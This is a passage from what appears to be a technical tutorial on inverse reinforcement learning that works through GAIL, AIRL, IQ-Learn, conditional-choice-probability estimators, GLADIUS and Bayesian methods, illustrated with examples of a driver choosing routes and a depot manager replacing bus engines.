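$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{E}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

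where $\mathbb{E}_E$ is the average over the demonstrator's visits and $\lambda$ sets the weight on entropy. For a single pair, the classifier maximises $\rho_\pi \log D + \rho_E \log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a)}.$$

If we scale the visits to add up to one and substitute this back, we get the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, up to a constant. It is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from the policy's visits and from the demonstrator's visits to the average of the two.

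The algorithm runs the policy, updates the classifier on the new visits, and then improves the policy with $-\log D$ as its reward, which is higher for pairs that look like the demonstrator's. Across nine simulated control tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance, and on a simulated humanoid it equalled the demonstrator. Behavioural cloning never got past 60 per cent on the humanoid. A cloned policy's small mistakes lead it into states that the demonstrator never visited, where it makes larger ones, whereas GAIL penalises the policy for drifting into those states. GAIL generally needed fewer demonstrations than cloning, except on one easy reaching task, but it needed about as many trial runs as reinforcement learning with the true reward.

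But its reward doesn't last. Suppose the classifier is always optimal, and the driver uses the motorway on eight mornings out of ten and the back streets on the other two.

| Policy's share of motorway mornings | Reward for motorway | Reward for back streets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1.10 |

The driver's preferences are the same in every row, but the reward changes because it measures the policy's current error. It favours the motorway when the policy takes it too rarely and the back streets when the policy takes it too often. Once the visits match, the classifier outputs one half everywhere and both roads get a reward of $\log 2$. Training a new policy on that reward would then not predict how the driver would respond to a higher motorway toll. A positive $\lambda$ prevents an exact match and so leaves some difference between the roads' rewards,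 but Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero for every task except one.

### Separating the reward from the policy

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the classifier but changed its form. Their method, AIRL, uses

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp(f(s,a))}{\exp(f(s,a)) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $f$ is a function to learn and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy's own action probability, which the algorithm already knows. $D$ is now the probability that the pair came from the demonstrator, the reverse of GAIL's convention. The policy's reward is

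$$\log D(s,a) - \log(1 - D(s,a)) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

so the policy maximises $f$ plus entropy, just as in the causal model. When the policy matches the demonstrator, $D$ is again one half everywhere, but this now requires $f(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. For the driver, $f$ ends up at −0.22 for the motorway and −1.61 for the back streets, and it stays there.

AIRL is closely related to guided cost learning. Fu and colleagues show that, when the policy is optimal for the current $f$, a classifier step has the same gradient as a reward update with importance weights. As in guided cost learning, the policy generates the samples. The main difference is that AIRL compares single state-action pairs. A version that compared whole trajectories did badly on all but the simplest of four tasks.

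A function that settles at $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is still a poor reward, though. It encodes the table of the demonstrator's choices, as the very flexible reward did in the single-choice model, and it goes on recommending the same actions after the environment has changed. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The terms in $h$ are a case of *potential shaping*. Along a trajectory they cancel except at the two ends, so they do not affect which policy is best. In the classifier, they can represent the part of the advantage that depends on what comes later, which leaves $g$, a function of the state alone, as the reward. Under restrictive conditions on the environment and the true reward, $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant.

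In one test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the wall moved after training. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The rewards that also depended on the action still favoured the old route, which the wall now blocked.

In the better-known test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated ant running forwards, then disabled and shrank its two front legs and trained a new policy on that reward.

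| What the disabled ant used | Average score over five runs |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on the whole-trajectory method's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy from the healthy ant, unchanged | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn round to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. This is good evidence that the reward carried over to a new body, though the ant reached only 41 per cent of the score it got with the true reward. The gap between AIRL and GAIL is partly due to only AIRL's policy being trained with the injured legs. The comparison is arguably still fair, since GAIL has no lasting reward to train on.

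The result may be fragile. *f-IRL* (2020), a later paper on a rival method, repeated the ant experiment using code from Fu and colleagues and reports that its runs of AIRL couldn't match the published performance. *oIRL* (2020) reports that AIRL scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg but −11.6 on an ant with legs of double length. These bodies differ from the one in the original experiment, so the 134.3 doesn't confirm the original score.

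Restricting the reward to states can also make imitation worse. On the half-cheetah, another simulated runner, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on the action but only 892 with a state-only reward, below the 988 scored by random actions. A modeller who wants a state-only reward for transfer should first check that it can still reproduce the demonstrations in the original environment.

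### Missing a place or visiting the wrong one

If a policy can match the demonstrator's visits exactly, it minimises every sensible divergence. The choice of divergence matters when no available policy can do this. Suppose there is an obstacle in the road, and the demonstrator's visits are 49 per cent to the left of it, 2 per cent to the middle and 49 per cent to the right. Only two policies are available. Policy C spreads its visits almost evenly, with 33, 34 and 33 per cent. Policy M nearly always goes left, with 96, 2 and 2 per cent.

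| Divergence | Policy C | Policy M | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Kullback–Leibler, demonstrator to policy | 0.33 | 1.24 | C |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler, policy to demonstrator | 0.70 | 0.58 | M |
| Jensen–Shannon, as GAIL uses it | 0.20 | 0.35 | C |

The forward divergence averages over the demonstrator's visits, so it is large when a policy rarely goes where the demonstrator does. Policy M hardly ever goes right, which alone adds 1.57 to its forward divergence. The reverse divergence averages over the policy's own visits, so it is large when the policy goes where the demonstrator doesn't. Policy C's trips through the middle add 0.96 to its reverse divergence. If the obstacle is a tree, a robot should use policy M, but policy C is better for predicting how much traffic passes on each side.

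All three belong to the family of *f-divergences*, which have the form

$$D_f(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, f\!\left(\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}\right)$$

for a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. (This $f$ has nothing to do with AIRL's.) Taking $f(u) = u\log u$ gives the forward divergence and $f(u) = -\log u$ the reverse one. Ho and Ermon's appendix shows how to build a regulariser for many members of the family.

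Maximum likelihood applies the forward divergence to the demonstrator's choices. Fu and colleagues derive AIRL from maximum likelihood, but their derivation assumes the policy is already the best for the current reward. If instead the classifier is fully trained at each step and $f(s,a)$ can take any value, the policy's reward is $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$. The average of this reward over the policy's visits is minus the reverse divergence, so AIRL would minimise that divergence and choose policy M in the example.

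f-MAX, a method from 2019, generalises AIRL so that the modeller can choose the f-divergence between state-action visits. It still trains the policy on a classifier's output. f-IRL compares visits to states alone and uses the divergence to update an explicit reward, which remains available for training new policies afterwards.

### Steadier updates

Adversarial training is often unstable because the reward and the policy change in response to each other, so small errors in one can disrupt the other. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, argue that several non-adversarial methods, including the basic form of f-IRL, amount to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. The same is true of inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), which learns action values first. Such methods can alternate between one round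 of policy improvement and one small reward update, without solving the whole planning problem in between.

The size of the reward step still has to be guessed. In the causal model, the log-likelihood is the demonstrations' average reward minus the soft value at the start. A gradient step treats the policy as fixed, but the policy will adapt to the new reward, which raises the soft value and reduces the gain. For the driver with two roads, suppose the back streets have reward 0 and the motorway has reward $x$. The log-likelihood per morning is then $0.8x - \log(1 + e^x)$. It is −0.69 at $x = 0$, peaks at −0.50 when $x = \log 4 \approx 1.4$, and falls to −1.01 by $x = 5$. If the policy were frozen at an even split, the formula would be $0.3x - \log 2$, which increases without limit as $x$ grows. A large enough step therefore makes the fit worse than it was at the start.

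Chen and colleagues take an approximation of the log-likelihood and subtract a penalty for changing the reward. The penalty is large enough that the result never exceeds the true log-likelihood, and the two are equal at the current reward. Any step that increases this lower bound must therefore also increase the likelihood. The guarantee assumes that the algorithm can compute the best policy for each reward exactly, which isn't possible in large environments. Their practical version, PIRO, adapts its step size instead, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it. They report that PIRO trained more stably than earlier methods and matched or beat them on simulated robots and on a model of real animal behaviour.

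### Planning ten roads ahead

The road network in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* has 200 million states. A computer can list them, but planning over all of them for every trip takes a lot of computation. A method like GAIL, which learns a policy, wouldn't help, because the correct turn at a junction depends on the driver's destination. A policy table would need separate entries for every destination, up to 200 million times as many as a table of rewards.

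The intermediate setting that did best in the earlier comparison treats ten choices as noisy, which also shortens the slow part of the planning. For each trip, an ordinary shortest-path search first finds the value of the best route to the destination from every road. The method then applies ten rounds of the soft Bellman update to those values. It trained 70 per cent faster than the full trajectory model and was slightly more accurate, perhaps because people plan in a similar way. The limited horizon also rules out the endless loops that can make the partition function infinite.

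To speed up training, the engineers also divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel. They merged each road that had only one exit with the road it led to and split up the busiest junctions, which together made training 2.7 times faster. Training the final model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, spread over many machines.

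The headline improvement of 16 to 24 per cent is over a baseline of travel time plus hand-tuned penalties. The 16 per cent is for cars worldwide, where the share of trips whose route the model predicted exactly rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent. The 24 per cent is for two-wheelers in a smaller set of cities. Most of the gain came from making the reward more flexible, and the choice of horizon mattered much less. In the smaller set of cities, the ten-step method matched 45.5 per cent of car trips with a linear reward and 50.3 per cent with one that combines a neural network and a separate parameter for every road segment.

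Agreement with the demonstrations also depended on the measure. The model with the per-segment parameters but no neural network matched 49.3 per cent of car trips, well above the linear reward. But its average negative log-likelihood was 26.7, against 3.9 for the linear reward, so it gave far lower probabilities to the routes people drove. The match rate matters more for an app that shows one best route, while the likelihood would matter more for a traffic forecast.

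Some of the 360 million parameters compensate for errors in the map data rather than describe drivers' preferences. For example, the map data wrongly marked a road segment in Nottingham as private property because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model fitted their trips by giving the segment a large positive reward, which corrects the route.

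## Fitting action values first and reading off the reward

The methods so far start with a candidate reward and work out the behaviour it implies, which takes planning. The reverse calculation is much cheaper. If we already have soft action values, the soft Bellman equation gives the reward with one subtraction:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

where $V$ is again the log-sum-exp of the action values.

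Several methods therefore fit $Q$ to the demonstrations and read off the reward at the end.

### Two states and one subtraction

Rust's 1987 study asked when a depot manager replaces bus engines. In a much smaller version, an engine is either sound or worn, and each month the manager keeps it or replaces it. A sound engine that is kept becomes worn half the time, and a worn one that is kept stays worn; replacing an engine always gives a sound one the next month. The discount factor is 0.9. The manager replaces 10 per cent of sound engines and 50 per cent of worn ones.

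Suppose someone has fitted the soft action values below. The state values are then −6.97 for a sound engine and −8.58 for a worn one.

| State and action | $Q$ | Average next $V$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, keep | −7.08 | −7.78 | −0.08 |
| Sound, replace | −9.28 | −6.97 | −3.00 |
| Worn, keep | −9.28 | −8.58 | −1.55 |
| Worn, replace | −9.28 | −6.97 | −3.00 |

For the first row, the engine is equally likely to be sound or worn next month, so the average next value is −7.78 and the reward is $-7.08 + 0.9 \times 7.78 \approx -0.08$. A sound engine costs almost nothing to run, a worn one costs 1.55 a month, and a replacement costs 3.

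Computing $Q$ from the rewards means repeating the soft Bellman update. Each pass is guaranteed to remove at least a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 99 per cent of the initial error can take 44 passes.

### IQ-Learn

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) uses the subtraction to avoid adversarial training. It starts from Ho and Ermon's max-min problem. The objective is the demonstrator's expected reward under the occupancy measure $\rho_E$, minus the policy's expected reward, the policy's entropy and the regulariser $\psi(r)$.

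For a fixed policy, let $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big(Q(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)\big)$ and replace the reward with $Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) V^\pi(s')$. Each reward corresponds to exactly one $Q$, so the substitution loses nothing. The policy's expected reward plus its entropy is now just $V^\pi$ at the starting state $s_0$, which leaves

$$\sum_{s,a} \rho_E(s,a)\Big(Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) V^\pi(s')\Big) - \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s_0)\right] - \psi(r).$$

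Apart from the regulariser $\psi$, the policy appears only through $V^\pi$, always with a minus sign. The minimising policy is therefore the one that makes $V^\pi$ as large as possible, and we already know it: the Boltzmann policy for $Q$, whose value is the log-sum-exp. Garg and colleagues prove that this remains true for regularisers that average a convex penalty over the demonstrator's visits. The inner problem is gone, and with a squared penalty of weight $c$ what remains is

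$$\max_Q \; \sum_{s,a} \rho_E(s,a)\big(r_Q(s,a) - c\, r_Q(s,a)^2\big) - \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_0)\right],$$

where $r_Q$ is the reward that the subtraction gives. This objective is concave in $Q$, so a table of action values has no false peaks to get stuck on. (A neural network may still have them.) With continuous actions, nobody can compute the log-sum-exp exactly, and the method trains an explicit policy alongside $Q$.

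*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) shows that without the squared penalty, the objective equals the average of $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ over the demonstrator's visits. This average is the log-likelihood of the demonstrator's choices, which behavioural cloning also maximises. Adding the same amount to both action values in the worn state changes the rewards but not this likelihood, so the choice among those rewards depends only on the penalty, which favours small ones.

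For the depot, a very weak squared penalty and a long record give this result:

| State and action | True reward | Reward the penalty selects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, keep | −0.08 | 0.19 |
| Sound, replace | −3.00 | −1.82 |
| Worn, keep | −1.55 | −0.17 |
| Worn, replace | −3.00 | 0.19 |

Both columns imply the observed replacement rates, but the second gives a small positive reward for replacing a worn engine. Suppose a better engine wears out in one month out of ten instead of one in two. Under the true reward, the manager would replace 66 per cent of worn engines, up from 50, because a new engine now lasts longer, but under the selected reward the rate would fall to 45 per cent. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and don't transfer easily.

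IQ-Learn was a large advance in imitation learning in 2021. From a single demonstration on the simulated humanoid, it scored 5,227 against the demonstrator's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233. On Atari games, with 20 demonstrations, it scored three to seven times as high as earlier methods, on a scale where random play is 0 and the demonstrator is 1. On a hopping robot, its rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.99. This is encouraging, but a correlation in one environment doesn't show whether the reward would still work if the dynamics changed.

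By 2026 IQ-Learn was a baseline for newer methods. Bajgar and colleagues trained it on two of the same games, again with 20 demonstrations, and compared it with cloning and with their own method, QVIRL, which learns a distribution over $Q$.

| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

IQ-Learn still had the highest average score on both games, though its lead over QVIRL is within the noise. Cloning scored nearly as well on Pong. But a policy can evidently play as well as the demonstrator without making the same choices. IQ-Learn was worse than QVIRL at predicting the demonstrator's choices in games held out from training, with a log-likelihood on Pong of −12.4 against QVIRL's −2.1.

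### Choice probabilities first

Economists had found another way to avoid repeated planning in 1993. Hotz and Miller noticed that choice probabilities already contain the differences between action values. Under the Boltzmann model with soft values,

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b).$$

The manager keeps nine sound engines for every one replaced, so keeping a sound engine must be worth $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ more than replacing it. The *conditional choice probability* estimator first estimates how often people choose each action, then uses the implied differences in value to estimate the reward. It needs the transition probabilities, but it doesn't have to solve the planning problem again for each candidate reward.

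One number per state is still missing, since the differences say nothing about the overall level of the values. A common way to supply it is to assume that the reward of one action, the *anchor action*, is known in every state. Call it $a_0$. Since $Q(s,a_0) = V(s) + \log \pi(a_0 \mid s)$, the soft Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = r(s,a_0) - \log \pi(a_0 \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a_0)\, V(s').$$

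Without the log-sum-exp, this is a set of linear equations, one for each state. If a replacement costs 3 in the depot's accounts, the sound-engine equation is $V = -3 + 2.30 + 0.9V$, so $V = -6.97$. The worn-engine value is then $-3 + 0.69 - 0.9 \times 6.97 = -8.58$. Adding the log probabilities to these values gives every $Q$, and the subtraction gives the rewards in the first table.

The estimates can be fragile when the anchor is rare. Suppose the manager's 10 per cent came from two replacements in 20 months with a sound engine. A third replacement in those months would raise the estimated cost of running a sound engine from 0.08 to 0.72 a month. The logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities, and discounting at 0.9 multiplies an error in the sound-engine equation by ten.

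### A classifier and some regressions

Tables and linear solvers don't work when the state is a long list of measurements. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) replaces both with standard prediction tools.

The method starts from the table-copying reward of the single-choice model, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which always reproduces the observed policy. Under this reward, every state has a soft value of zero because the action probabilities add to one. Every other reward that fits the behaviour differs from this one by potential shaping, so the modeller only has to find the shaping that satisfies what is known about the true reward. That knowledge can be more general than an anchor, since the modeller specifies a reference policy $\mu$ and the average reward $g(s)$ that $\mu$ earns in each state.

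The method, GenPQR, has two stages:

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Find the value of following $\mu$ when the reward is $\log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s)$. This value $W$ satisfies
$$W(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s')\, W(s',a')\Big].$$

The reward is then $W(s,a) - \sum_b \mu(b \mid s) W(s,b) + g(s)$. With "always replace" as $\mu$ and −3 as $g$, this gives the depot's true rewards again.

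The second stage is a series of regressions. Each one uses the previous estimate of $W$ to compute the right-hand side for every recorded transition, then fits a new $W$ to those targets. This stage is not specific to inverse reinforcement learning.

The main comparison is with DeepPQR, an earlier method that needs an anchor action and learns that action's value only from transitions where the demonstrator took it. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor, GenPQR cut the mean squared error in the reward from 2.60 to 0.91 using the same policy estimates. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the gain was small, from 0.70 to 0.60. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. This is good evidence for using every transition, but it all comes from one simulated environment with deterministic transitions.

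The error bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* grows when the demonstrator rarely takes actions that are likely under $\mu$, when $\gamma$ is close to 1, and when some choice probabilities are close to zero. This makes a nearly perfect demonstrator difficult to learn from. The regression model must also be able to represent each new target closely.

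### Confidence intervals

Some questions can be answered without the true reward. Suppose we want to know how much better the manager would do by replacing every worn engine than by never replacing any, starting with a sound engine. The two policies are worth −9.85 and −12.84 under the true reward, and −2.88 and −5.86 under the reward $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. The difference is the same, about 3. The two rewards give the same difference for any two policies, provided the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay fixed.

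Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use this fact to build confidence intervals in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. The difference depends only on choice probabilities and transitions, which we can estimate from the record. But flexible estimators such as neural networks reduce noise by introducing some bias, and plugging in their output carries that bias into the answer. Van der Laan et al. therefore work out how the answer responds to small errors in each estimated quantity, then use the data to correct for the leading part of the error. With enough data, and if the original estimates improve fast enough, the corrected answer is approximately normally distributed around the truth, with a spread that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ trajectories.

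The intervals measure sampling error under a Boltzmann model with a known discount factor, so they don't get wider if the manager chooses in some other way.

### GLADIUS and the single next state

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, object that methods based on matching visits, including IQ-Learn, may return a $Q$ that fails the Bellman equation, which would make the subtraction invalid. In a later lecture note, Kang upholds the objection for GAIL but not for IQ-Learn. In GAIL, matching visits constrains only a weighted average of Bellman errors, so positive errors in some states can cancel negative ones in others. IQ-Learn defines its reward by the subtraction, so its $Q$ and reward agree automatically. Its weakness is instead that a penalty determines the level of the values, as in the depot example.

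Some counterfactual analysis is possible even when the reward is known only up to changes that preserve the policy, although Kang and colleagues also call it impossible in that case. If the price of engines rises by 1, we can subtract 1 from the replacement rewards in either column of the IQ-Learn table and get the same prediction. The two columns give different predictions only when there is a change in how the engines wear or how the manager discounts.

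The paper's method, GLADIUS, fits $Q$ using two criteria jointly. The likelihood of the observed choices fixes the differences between action values, and the squared Bellman error at the anchor action fixes their level. Neither criterion contains an unknown reward, and the method never estimates transition probabilities.

This last advantage causes a difficulty. A record normally contains one next state for each choice, not the average over all possible next states. If we put that single next state into the squared error, its average is

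$$\big(\text{Bellman error}\big)^2 + \gamma^2\, \mathrm{Var}\big(V(s')\big).$$

The second term doesn't shrink as data accumulate, and fitting can reduce it by making the possible next states look equally good. Suppose we know the rewards for keeping engines and want to infer the cost of replacing them. If we fix the choice probabilities at their true values and minimise this average over unlimited data, we estimate that replacing a worn engine costs 1.64 and replacing a sound one costs 2.71, when both cost 3. IQ-Learn's squared penalty has the same bias if we compute it from single next states.

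GenPQR's regressions avoid the problem because each target comes from the previous estimate and stays fixed during the fit, so the regression simply averages over next states. However, Kang and colleagues warn that repeated fitting of this kind can diverge, even with unlimited data. GLADIUS keeps the squared error and subtracts the unwanted term. It trains a second function $\zeta(s,a)$ to predict the average of $V(s')$, and solves

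$$\min_Q \max_\zeta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log \pi_Q(a \mid s) + \mathbf{1}_{a = a_0}\Big\{\big(r(s,a_0) + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a_0)\big)^2 - \gamma^2\big(V(s') - \zeta(s,a_0)\big)^2\Big\}\Big],$$

where $\pi_Q$ is the Boltzmann policy for $Q$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}_{a=a_0}$ is 1 when the demonstrator took the anchor action and 0 otherwise. The algorithm alternates small steps on $\zeta$ and $Q$, and the reward is $Q(s,a) - \gamma\zeta(s,a)$. If every action has one certain outcome, the variance is zero and the method can drop $\zeta$.

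Kang and colleagues prove that GLADIUS reaches the true $Q$ at the states the demonstrator reaches, with a statistical error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ recorded transitions. The proof assumes that the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model with soft values, that the anchor action's reward is known in every state, and that the class of functions contains the true $Q$. It also assumes that the fitted model is flexible enough for training to adjust its outputs at the recorded points independently. Very wide neural networks satisfy this condition with high probability, but it's hard to know whether a network of practical size does. In simulations of the bus-engine problem, including a version with a very large state space, GLADIUS matched or beat existing methods. Its Bellman term uses only anchor transitions, so it should perform worse when the anchor action is rare, much as DeepPQR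 does.

### States nobody visited

The guarantee covers only states that the demonstrator reaches. In theory this is a mild restriction, because a Boltzmann demonstrator sometimes takes every action and so eventually reaches every state those actions lead to. But a finite record of a careful demonstrator is missing some of those states.

The gaps can distort rewards in states that the demonstrator did visit. Suppose that one in ten worn engines left in service fails within the month, and that another depot then takes over the bus. The record contains failures but no choices made after them. The reward for keeping a worn engine depends on the value of a failed one, which the demonstrations provide no information about. If the network's estimate of that value is 10 too high, the inferred reward for keeping a worn engine is 0.9 too low.

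The version of IQ-Learn that interacts with the environment takes half its training samples from the learned policy's own runs. These samples include where the policy's actions lead in new states, but not what the demonstrator would have chosen there. Another option is pessimism, which means penalising high values outside the record. Kang describes a 2023 method by Zeng and colleagues that does this, and suggests that GLADIUS could use the same penalty. The penalty would help keep a robot near familiar states, but at the depot it could bias the reward the other way. If it made the value of a failed engine 10 too low, the manager would seem to mind running worn engines less than they do.

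## Keeping a probability distribution over rewards

In the bus depot example, two very different rewards implied the same replacement rates. IQ-Learn returned only the one its penalty favoured, so the user couldn't tell from the output that the other existed. *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* instead gives every candidate reward a probability, so the user can see how far the demonstrations narrow down the possible rewards.

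The posterior is again proportional to the prior times the likelihood, using the single-choice likelihood normalised over the actions in each state. A small example has one state, two actions, $\beta = 2$ and only two candidate rewards. Action 1 is worth 1 more than action 2 under reward A and 1 less under reward B. The observer starts at 50 per cent for each reward, then sees the demonstrator choose actions 1, 1 and 2.

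| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of action 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Likelihood of 1, 1, 2 | 0.0925 | 0.0125 |
| Posterior | 88% | 12% |

Each choice of action 1 multiplies the odds on A by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and each choice of action 2 divides them by the same number, so the third choice cancels the second. The posterior on A depends heavily on $\beta$. For the same three choices, it is 62 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99 per cent at $\beta = 5$.

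*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* gives $\beta$ its own prior and infers it together with the reward, instead of fixing it. Choices identify only the product of $\beta$ and the reward's scale, so the priors determine how to divide that product between the two.

### Choosing a prior

Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems. An observer who knows nothing about the rewards can use a uniform distribution between a minimum and a maximum reward. If most states probably have negligible rewards, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution centred on zero is better. For a task with a goal, they propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the allowed range, so that each state probably has either a very high or a very low reward.

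All of these priors treat each state's reward as independent of the others. In an adventure game, this would waste information. Once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked, so states that differ only in the door should have similar rewards. For such games, Ramachandran and Amir use a prior based on the Ising model from the physics of magnets, which links the rewards of neighbouring states. In simulated games, they recovered the rewards better with this prior than with the uniform and Gaussian priors.

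A prior can also exclude answers that nobody believes. The rewards found by the margin method and by maximum likelihood both implied that the motorway driver enjoys paying tolls. A prior that assigns zero probability to positive toll weights rules this out, but the observer has to supply that knowledge because the driver's choices don't contain it.

### PolicyWalk

We can compute the posterior exactly when there are only two candidate reward functions, but if each of 100 states has its own reward, we would have to add up prior times likelihood over a 100-dimensional space. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* avoids this sum by taking a random walk through the space that spends time at each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, and the sum cancels from that ratio.

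Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward vectors:

1. Start at a random reward vector and find its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward vector at random.
3. Compute the action values of the current policy under the new reward. If some other action is now better in some state, update the policy, which usually takes only a few steps because the reward has barely changed.
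4. Move to the new reward with probability 1 if its posterior probability is higher, and otherwise with probability equal to the ratio of new to old. If the move fails, count the old reward again.
5. Repeat from step 2, and average the visited rewards to estimate the posterior mean.

With a uniform prior, the walk provably comes within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to $N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $N$ states. The proof requires the largest allowed reward to shrink in proportion to $1/N$. The paper treats this as harmless because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards. But at a fixed $\beta$, smaller rewards describe a more random demonstrator, and raising $\beta$ to compensate would break the proof. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a large problem with a competent demonstrator.

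### Acting on the average reward

A robot can't follow a distribution over rewards directly; it needs a policy. Ramachandran and Amir show that if the aim is the highest expected return, the robot can average the rewards and plan for the average. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value of a state is a weighted sum of rewards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} w_\pi(s,s')\, r(s'),$$

where $w_\pi(s,s')$ is the discounted number of visits to $s'$ after starting from $s$. These visits depend on the policy and the transitions, not on the reward. Averaging over the posterior therefore gives

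$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s)\right] = \sum_{s'} w_\pi(s,s')\, \mathbb{E}[r(s')],$$

and the policy that maximises the right-hand side is the optimal policy for the posterior-mean reward. (They state the result for several ways of combining losses across starting states, but the argument only works for a plain or weighted sum.)

The step from the first line to the second requires the transitions to be known and the same under every candidate reward. Suppose an observer doesn't know how often the motorway jams and sees a driver avoid it. Either it jams often or the driver hates tolls, so the reward and the transitions are correlated under the posterior, and the average of their product no longer equals the product of their averages. The result also holds only among policies that learn nothing more about the reward. A robot that could ask a question halfway through might do better with a different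 plan.

Even with known transitions, the result fails when the objective depends on more than the average reward. Suppose a robot can cross an unfamiliar red patch of floor or go round it for a known penalty of 5. The posterior gives a 95 per cent probability that the penalty for crossing is 1 and a 5 per cent probability that it is 50. The average penalty for crossing is 3.45, so the mean-reward policy crosses. A robot that must avoid disasters should go round, but the average alone doesn't show that the penalty could be as high as 50.

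### Policies for a cautious agent

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, keep the spread. Their method, BROIL, uses *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average return under the worst few per cent of the posterior. Writing $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, the method maximises

$$w\, \mathbb{E}_r[J_r(\pi)] + (1-w)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_r[J_r(\pi)].$$

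At $w = 1$ this is the mean-reward policy, and at $w = 0$ only the bad cases count. If the bad cases are the worst 5 per cent, the robot at the red patch crosses only when $w$ is above about 0.97. The return $J_r(\pi)$ already averages over randomness in the environment, so this caution comes only from uncertainty about the reward.

The return under each reward sampled from the posterior is a weighted sum of state-action visits, so the problem is a linear program over occupancy measures. An ordinary laptop solved cases with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

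One of their examples, which resembles the bus depot, is a factory machine that ages through four states. Leaving it alone is usually cheap but may be very expensive. The policy optimized for the average reward never replaces any parts. The most cautious policy always replaces them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two before it. Moderate settings of $w$ slightly lowered the average return but greatly improved the return in the bad cases.

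Brown and colleagues also show that the most cautious policy depends on whether return is measured relative to the demonstrator's or in absolute terms. In a grid of white and red cells, a demonstrator walked only on white, and the posterior left the penalty for red very uncertain. With relative return, the most cautious policy avoids red altogether. With absolute return, it cuts through one red cell, because white cells may carry penalties too and the shortcut crosses fewer cells in total. The relative measure seems safer for a robot among people, provided the demonstrator's own behaviour was acceptable. As *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains, a policy can still beat the demonstrator where the posterior is confident. However, attending only to the bad cases can make a policy too cautious, such as a car that never merges onto a busy road.

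### The single most probable reward

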